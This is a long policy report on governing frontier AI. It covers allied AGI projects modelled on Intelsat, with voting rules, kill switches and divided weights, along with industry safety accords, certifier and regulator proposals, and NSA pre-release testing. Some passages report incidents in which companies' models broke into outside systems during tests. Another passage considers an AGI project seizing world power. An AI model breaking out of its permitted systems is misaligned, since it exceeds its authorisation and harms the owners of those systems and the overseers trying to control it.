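The scheme depends on controlling access to chips. A company that broke the domestic rules couldn't buy enough chips to train a frontier model, and a country that refused the safeguards couldn't import them. If the partnership went well, manufacturers would sell it the newest chips first, or even exclusively for a time. Private developers would then have to join it or work with older chips, although no law would ban them from training frontier models.

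Chips suit this purpose because few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas the nuclear goods that exporting countries control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Advanced AI chips also go out of date quickly, so countries can't rely on a stockpile. To catch smugglers, inspectors could send a chip an encrypted challenge and time its reply, which would arrive slightly late if the chip was farther away than its owner claimed.

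The scheme assumes that better AI will keep requiring more computing power in large, visible datacentres. Belfield accepts that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made those datacentres less important. The scheme also has less to build on in the United States than when he wrote in September 2024, because President Trump rescinded President Biden's reporting rules four months later.

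### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, which published Davidson and Hadshar's tentative case for several competing companies, has also published the most detailed design for an allied project. The design is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network.

The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the country shared the project to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries, which imposing an American system on everyone would have undermined. The United States also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. Negotiators signed an interim agreement in 1964, two years after Congress committed the country to a shared system, and Intelsat covered the globe by 1969.

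The United States began with about 60% of the votes. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required the total vote for fourteen kinds of important decision to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points. So the Americans needed some allied support, but nobody could outvote them. For some decisions, the required margin fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans alone couldn't block those decisions forever. The allies accepted these terms partly because they expected to negotiate better ones later, and the permanent agreement of 1973 did cap the American share at 40%.

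Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Five of the nine founders would be the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because they are important to chip-making.

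Other countries, including Taiwan, and large companies could buy in later. Forethought wouldn't make Taiwan a founder, despite its chip factories, because leaving it out of the founding group might make China more willing to join. Belfield would instead include Taiwan and leave out China.

Member countries would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved it and could check that the model wouldn't meaningfully automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI development, but Forethought would accept that in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project stop at critical moments.

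Three physical safeguards would restrain the United States. Half the computing power would be in other founders' territory. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the datacentres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

Forethought calls the design tentative and doesn't plan to develop it further. Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems safe.

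### How one vote would work

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries that followed its rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies would receive profits but no votes. Countries would vote according to their shares, so the United States could win any routine vote alone. A major decision, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

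Suppose the United States wants to release a model's weights. Countries own all the shares and can vote with them, and the other eight founders have equal stakes of just under 1.9% each. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan support the release. That makes six of the nine founders, which is enough, but they have only 61.4% of the votes and need 66.7%, so they need another 5.3 points from other countries. If Japan changes sides, the four opposing founders can block the release with 7.5% of the shares, however everyone else votes.

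If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would amount to 67.5% of those votes, which is more than two-thirds. The same is true at the start, before anyone has bought the 23%. Requiring the founders' separate approval would still restrain the United States, but Forethought's draft treaty omits that requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If only voting shares counted, the United States could then make every decision alone, including amending the treaty. Intelsat's rule avoided this problem because it always required votes from members other than the largest.

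### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

The voting rules could matter far more than they did for satellites. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever first builds AGI will have to decide whom the AGI obeys when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI then quickly leads to superintelligence, the board could gain control of systems that might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. The board would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended to create one, and it would give up that power only if it chose to.

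This depends on AI progress being very fast, lasting a long time and happening mostly inside one project. Forethought doesn't know whether progress will go this way, but thinks the possibility is serious enough to affect how governments design a project. A company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government could take it over first. An alliance might get there more easily than a single country, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong rivals outside. Sharing the project could therefore make a world government more likely, but reduce the chance that one person would control it.

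Forethought justifies leaving most countries without much power on the grounds that avoiding one-person rule matters most. It argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. These are reasons to prefer an alliance of democracies to a dictator, but people outside the alliance would still have good reason to object to being governed without a vote.

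The temporary arrangement would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. Waiting to negotiate permanent terms suited Intelsat's smaller members because they expected American technological dominance to decline. But if AGI made the United States even stronger, its allies would negotiate the permanent treaty from a weaker position than they had when negotiating the temporary one.

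### A one-month pause and convention

Countries could also postpone the negotiations until rapid progress was about to begin. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes that the United States commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month once AI crosses an agreed threshold. A panel of experts would decide when that had happened, guided by technical benchmarks and data on investment and the economy.

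During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties. These might cover limits on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and ways to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, though the United States would probably have the final say.

The threshold would give politicians a definite event to prepare for instead of a gradual change, and the delegates could consult better AI advisers than exist today. A month's delay would also do little harm if the American lead were about a year, as Trump said in September 2026. But rivals would get an extra month to steal the leading model. If progress took days, the convention would start too late, and if it took many years, ordinary diplomacy could be enough. The panel might also raise the alarm over a benchmark that turned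 out to mean little.

Enforcement is the hardest part, because soon after the convention the United States might be strong enough to ignore whatever it had signed. The delegates could require further development to take place in a shared project, but they would need safeguards such as kill switches and divided weights.

### Why the United States might agree

Allies have money and technology the United States needs. Belfield expected the largest computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which several governments could borrow more easily than one. The most advanced chips depend on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Forethought writes that if Washington refused to share, allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, sell it to China, ban their citizens from American AI projects or start a rival project. It admits that many of these threats seem unlikely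 now, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they expected AGI soon and feared losing all influence.

In June 2026, the American government sought partners in AI but was willing to cut off their access to the best models, which suggests that it feels little need to share control. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the Commerce Department's order against foreign users. Several accounts cited in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describe the order as the first export control on specific AI models. On 25 June, with the order still in force, the United States announced plans to expand Pax Silica, its international AI consortium, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's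 AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

How much allies should give up for a place in a shared project depends on how far the best models are ahead of cheap or open ones. If the gap is small, allies can manage without the project. If it is large and growing, Winter-Levy expects the United States to restrict access more aggressively, and thinks a key position in the supply chain may be some countries' best protection. But Washington would also have the most to lose by sharing in that case.

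The allies could try to work without the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve some technological independence. Belfield thinks a joint project without the United States could slow the American one and might even compete with it. But he doubts that the threat of such a project is very credible, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

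### How excluded countries might react

Belfield says a country that can't win the race has three choices: accept American dominance, make a deal or threaten force. He wants the partnership to encourage a deal by sharing edited safety assessments with its rivals and perhaps letting them inspect its sites. The partnership's step-by-step growth would also make it harder to hide an equally large secret project. But the partnership would deny China the best chips, and China might find an alliance of all the main suppliers more threatening than the United States alone.

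Forethought's proposal relies more on rewards. Countries that stopped training frontier models would receive some of the profits, access to certain models and a promise that the members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut off AI-related trade with countries that refused. If every country qualified for the reserved shares, China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9% of the project. That is very little for giving up a serious chance of building AGI itself. The promise about sovereignty would also be hard to enforce against a project with superintelligence, so China would have good reason to keep sabotage as an option.

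Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI. The effort would include China from the start, but it would need both Chinese and American support.

### What happens if a member leaves

A country could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. It had to pay what it owed, and the remaining members took over its share. Taiwan's government gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December, according to a United Nations treaty record. Such a departure did little damage because the other members kept control of the satellites.

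Forethought's draft treaty has no rules for leaving. A country that left an AGI project would take its researchers' knowledge with it, and perhaps the datacentres on its territory. The Netherlands could do far more harm by leaving than New Zealand, because the project would need Dutch chip-making machines.

Even the Dutch threat might weaken once the project had enough chips. Belfield's point about chips going out of date suggests that suppliers would regain their influence with each new generation of chips. But if AI advanced to superintelligence within a single generation, suppliers might never get another chance to use that influence.

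An American exit would be the most dangerous. The United States would host half of the computing power and probably the company that had built the models. The other founders could use the kill switches and refuse to unlock the weights. But the weights have to be unlocked while a model is running, so officials who controlled a datacentre might copy them before the allies reacted.

The kill switches also create a danger if one angry government, or a spy with access, could use them to shut down the whole project. Forethought has considered a milder version that the United States might accept more readily. Each founding country would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. This would limit the damage that one country could do, but it would also let the United States leave and keep its own chips running.

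## Company self-regulation, outside audits and binding civilian law

An allied project would take years to negotiate, and companies would keep releasing new models in the meantime. Many people who oppose a government takeover, whether by one country or several, still want someone other than the developer to check those models. In the United States, they mostly argue over four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
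|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation with audits | Each company | Its own staff and an auditor it hires | The company |
| Licensed private certifiers | Private bodies licensed by the state | The same private bodies | The company, though it may lose its certificate |
| Public oversight | Legislature and regulator | The regulator, or evaluators it licenses | The regulator in some proposals, only the company in others |
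| Prohibition | Legislature | A new government department | The legislature, in advance |

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Each company promised four layers of protection:

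1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

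The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The last clause says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the language on hacking follows a series of accidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which their models reached outside systems during tests.

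The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the White House AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each must form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board is weaker, because each company only "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

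Hiring an auditor by a certain date is easy, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and release several models before the first audit was complete. None of the four layers requires the company to delay a release until the audit is done or to publish the auditor's findings.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the Accord, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Trump called the document "morally binding", but according to Newsweek's commentary, summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), morality is perhaps the last thing people associate with corporate boardrooms.

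Other laws might cover some breaches. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, as it has with companies that broke their privacy policies. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. But these laws punish false statements, so a company that admitted missing a deadline might avoid liability under both. It would also be hard to prove that a promise of "robust" controls was false.

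The best argument for the Accord is speed, because Congress had passed no comparable law and the companies already had the staff and access to start checking their models. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

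A company's leaders can ignore their own safety staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team, the Accord's second layer, would not have helped much if it could only warn the same executives. A board committee might have helped, because it would have heard the warning from someone other than those executives. But even independent directors answer to shareholders. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

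Hired auditors have a similar conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron while approving its misleading accounts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The Accord creates no such board, so an AI company can choose an auditor that is unlikely to challenge it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no security incident had prompted the decision and that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, six weeks is a large part of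 any lead Anthropic had.

Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it announced a costly delay when it had new shareholders to please.

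Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the longer delay matters less than the shorter one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a model in which the six weeks postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run, and its other research continued. The waiting period would apply again with every new model. If Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

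These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic delayed mainly to improve security and alignment before training started. If it used the six weeks well, the delay could be worth much more than three days. But outsiders can't easily tell whether it did, because Anthropic set the higher standard itself and will decide when it has met it.

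Amodei hopes that such decisions spread. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field by leading.

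In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the bargain is worth it. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the more basic objection that even if Amodei is sincere, Anthropic is winning a commercial race, and nobody should trust one competitor to set the pace for the whole industry. Amodei's answer is to ask for a law that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals.

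### Private certifiers with a state licence

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, wanted to keep private checkers but stop companies from simply picking their own. He proposed a scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It works like this:

1. A legislature authorizes a government body to license private certifiers, which must have technical expertise and be independent of the AI industry.
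2. Each certifier publishes safety and security standards. Developers can apply for a certificate, but no law makes them do so.
3. The certifier audits each developer regularly and can withdraw the certificate.
4. A certified developer gets protection from tort lawsuits, in which victims claim compensation for harm, when the harm comes from a customer's misuse of its model. It loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
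5. The government reviews the certifiers and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for failing to block the attack. The case fails if the developer showed only ordinary carelessness, but it can go ahead if the developer knew its safeguards didn't work and told the certifier they did. The protection wouldn't apply if the model had broken into the hospital by itself during a test, because no customer misused it. The accidents that preceded the White House Accord were of this kind, so Ball's incentive would have been weakest where the companies had the most trouble.

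The scheme depends on developers wanting protection from lawsuits. A company that expects a 1% chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit over misuse would value that protection at about $20 million a year. It would pay $5 million for a certificate, but not if meeting the certifier's standards also delayed a release and cost it $100 million. Certifiers can therefore be strict only if developers fear being held liable, and so far there is little evidence of how often courts will hold developers responsible for what their customers do.

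Certifiers would also compete for clients, and a lenient one might attract more of them. This happened with credit-rating agencies, which also had government recognition, before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their mortgage investments, could switch agencies if they disliked a rating, and got top ratings for many investments that later collapsed. Ball's safeguard is the threat to revoke a certifier's licence. If its clients then lost their legal protection, developers would have some reason to avoid certifiers with bad reputations. But the government would need enough expertise to spot lax certification before a disaster exposed it, and the scheme is attractive partly because the government lacks that expertise.

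Amodei objects to the liability protection, arguing that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability can't ensure safety by itself. A defender of Ball's proposal could reply that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for such general-purpose systems. With a published standard, developers would know in advance what was expected of them, rather than learning it from a jury years later. That is a good reason to let courts treat a certificate as evidence of care, but a weaker one for blocking lawsuits altogether, since victims would then bear the loss from mistakes that the certifier and the developer made.

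Nobody in Ball's scheme can order a company to hold back a model. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, but the company can still release the model if it thinks the release is worth more than the protection the certificate gives.

### A regulator that can say no

Amodei proposes federal laws that would require developers to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would also have to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who could check whether the company actually followed its safety practices. The government could block a model's training, internal use or public release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

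He also wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of the next one. A regulator could make the wait much longer. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Lifland supports the limit but would prefer a longer wait.

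OpenAI asked for a federal framework in its June 2026 blueprint. In a memo on 30 November, its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The proof would come before training, so a company without convincing safeguards would have to stop. Someone would need to judge the proof, and a regulator is the obvious candidate, since rivals would be unlikely to trust each other's verdicts.

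*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's 2026 framework, is more cautious and proposes an evaluator that can't block a release. Officials couldn't use such an evaluator to punish a company they disliked, and the company would remain fully responsible for its decision. The evaluator's findings could still matter if customers, insurers and courts took them seriously. But a company determined to release a dangerous model could do so despite the evaluator's warning.

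The Fable 5 episode suggests that officials with an unfavourable evaluation but no power to act on it would have good reason to send another export-control letter. A narrow blocking power with written reasons, a time limit and a right of appeal would probably protect companies better than an evaluator with no power.

Deciding when to use that power would still be hard. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure that avoids arbitrary and secret judgements, but Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of measuring AI risk is immature. Lifland would still give the government the power, because companies are worse placed to weigh the public's interest against their own. A procedure can require officials to explain their decisions and let a judge check whether they followed the rules, but it can't settle whether a model is dangerous.

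Any regulator would also need people who understand frontier models. CAISI, the most obvious place to find them, grew weaker during 2026. Congress could make up for some of the lost expertise by licensing outside evaluators, as Amodei suggests, but the government would still need people who could judge the evaluators' work. A legal duty to test models would at least guarantee a regulator access to them, which CAISI gets only when companies volunteer it.

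### Do the companies want to be regulated?

Anthropic's essay and OpenAI's memo appeared on the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for global action. VandeHei and Allen (2026) concluded in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the companies were begging someone to stop them because they didn't trust themselves or each other.

The companies asked for limits, but not for a halt to AI development. Amodei asked for a government power to block models from his own company, Anthropic, but he calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow down only enough to build AI safely. OpenAI's proposal likewise assumes that companies will keep crossing thresholds.

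Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the suspicion that the companies want to secure their position and keep out new competitors.

One way to test Sacks's charge is to see whether the companies also ask for rules that would hurt them. A company looking after only its own interests would probably want federal law to override stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both, and Lotz quotes him as saying a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". The waiting period would also bind the leading companies most, because it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. But he also supports tighter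 controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. His proposals look more sincere than Sacks allows, but Congress could still protect smaller companies by applying the expensive duties only above a high threshold of computing power.

Congress may be more willing to act in 2027. ABC News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the companies' warnings in September 2026. Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. But a bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves.

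### Laws already in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already imposes legal duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The law doesn't let the state delay a release.

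The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

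The EU's AI Act lets developers release a model without prior approval, but the European Commission can investigate the model and require the company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Few other civilian bodies have the legal power to remove a frontier model. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

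One large gap in the law is that it mostly applies after a company puts a model on the European market. If a company keeps a model in California for its own research, the law covers it weakly, if at all. This matters more as companies use their best unreleased models to build the next ones. Amodei's proposals would cover this internal use, but a European regulator probably couldn't without American help.

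The Act also deliberately excludes AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which would hardly have accepted a law that let the EU inspect their intelligence services. The civilian version of a commercial model remains covered even if the developer also sells a copy to an army, but a special version for a spy agency may fall outside the law, however dangerous it is.

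Defenders of the exclusion can argue that civilian inspectors lack the clearances and expertise to judge weapons, and that human-rights law and national parliaments still constrain the agencies. But some parliaments watch their agencies much more closely than others, and the exclusion removes the public's best-equipped AI regulator from some of the uses that most need oversight. As a result, Europe regulates commercial models through civilian law and leaves oversight of the security agencies to national governments. In the United States, the security agencies also help judge commercial models.

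### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar doubt that any regulator could make superintelligence safe. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with any listed "precursor" trait, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and repeated his demand for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

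A ban on superintelligence avoids the hardest part of regulation, deciding whether a particular system is safe enough, but officials would still have to decide which systems the ban covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Supporters could reply that a ban has to take effect before the dangerous system exists, so it must cover some systems that are still harmless. This justifies a margin of safety, but widening the margin would forbid more of the products people find useful and make the law harder to pass.

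In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. This ban is also hard to define. Amodei notes that Anthropic and other companies have for years used AI to write code that filters training data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement. A law that banned all of this would stop ordinary engineering, but a ban on only the extreme case might allow nearly everything that leads to it. Amodei's waiting period doesn't require lawmakers to decide which uses to ban, because it limits when companies may use a new model to improve the next one, whatever the task.

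The other main objection is that China would carry on. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home can't be enough. He would use the pause to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

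Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two of careful work is enough, a regulator with the power to delay individual models might be sufficient, and a ban would give up great benefits in medicine and science for little added safety. If it takes decades, regulators would have to decide whether to delay each new model under pressure from companies that had already spent billions on it. A ban would spare them that pressure, but it would need more inspection than any milder arrangement, because a single hidden project could defeat it.

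## Intelligence agencies as testers of unreleased models

Congress hasn't created a regulator that can hold back a dangerous model. In the meantime, the National Security Agency (NSA) judges new models' hacking abilities under the executive order of 2 June 2026, and outsiders can check very little of its work.

### From Mythos to the executive order

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and chose who could use it. It began with around 40 organizations, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. By June the number was 150, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Participants were supposed to fix their software before criminals or foreign spies had a similar model. No law required Anthropic to be this careful, and the next company to build such a model might be less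 careful.

Parts of the government also wanted to use the model. Two unnamed sources said in April that the NSA was already using it, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk two months earlier.

Trump's advisers disagreed about how to respond. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand. Duncan and Zakrzewski (2026) reported in The Washington Post that technology executives and his former AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied him at the last minute. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

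The order he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days. Sacks called this a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, the only other notable change was that officials would have to consult the commerce secretary. The dispute therefore seems to have been mostly about delay, and much less about whether an intelligence agency should judge the models.

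### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It plans to give the model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

The company can choose to start by asking the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect American networks, share responsibility for designing this test. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so the company may never learn how its model scored.

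The NSA's director then makes the decision. The Federal Register text is ambiguous about whether the director sets the general threshold, judges each model against it, or does both. The director must consult CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, but doesn't need their agreement.

A company can decline the program but not the label, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, has pointed out. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company would need some other law to challenge a label it thought was wrong. Koopman's point matters less before a model's release, because the NSA can't easily test a model that nobody has given it. A company that stayed out of the program would probably get the label after launch, if at all.

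If the model is covered, the company can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does, although Breaking Defense and others describe the period as 30 days before publication. In this example, the government could have the model from 30 January, 61 days before the public launch.

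The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let organizations that run critical infrastructure find and repair their weaknesses first. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. But early access to the best model is also commercially valuable, and the order doesn't set criteria for choosing among competing banks.

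On 1 April the company can release the model, whatever the agencies found. Under the order, the testing provisions cannot be used to require a licence or approval, but the government keeps its other legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

| Step | Who decides | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
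| Asking whether the model is covered | The company | Yes |
| Classified benchmark | The agencies | Only by keeping an unreleased model from them |
| "Covered frontier model" label | The NSA's director | No |
| Up to 30 days of government access | The company | Yes |
| Choice of trusted partners | The company and the government | Yes |
| Public release | The company | The order gives officials no power to block it, but other laws might |

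A company that volunteers its model may therefore be giving officials the evidence for an export-control letter. If it refuses, officials may suspect it is hiding something. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic will affect companies' willingness to comply with the order. It also warns that a voluntary scheme will miss dangers if major developers stay out or 30 days is too short to find them.

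### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to work out the details. On 4 August they went over the finished framework with leading companies at the White House. Three people familiar with the discussions said the administration didn't plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official explained that the administration didn't have to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified.

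Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national-security risks. Officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", according to a person familiar with the briefing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The framework appears to leave out models with published weights, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government seems to have approved them.

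Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments where even the developer's employees would have limited access. This would partly close a gap in many proposals, which overlook what companies do with their models before releasing them. But it would make Sacks's promise of no delay harder to keep. A 30-day review delays a company little if its staff can keep working on the model, but much more if the model is finished and they can barely use it.

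The secrecy has annoyed people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer, who wants far less regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime".

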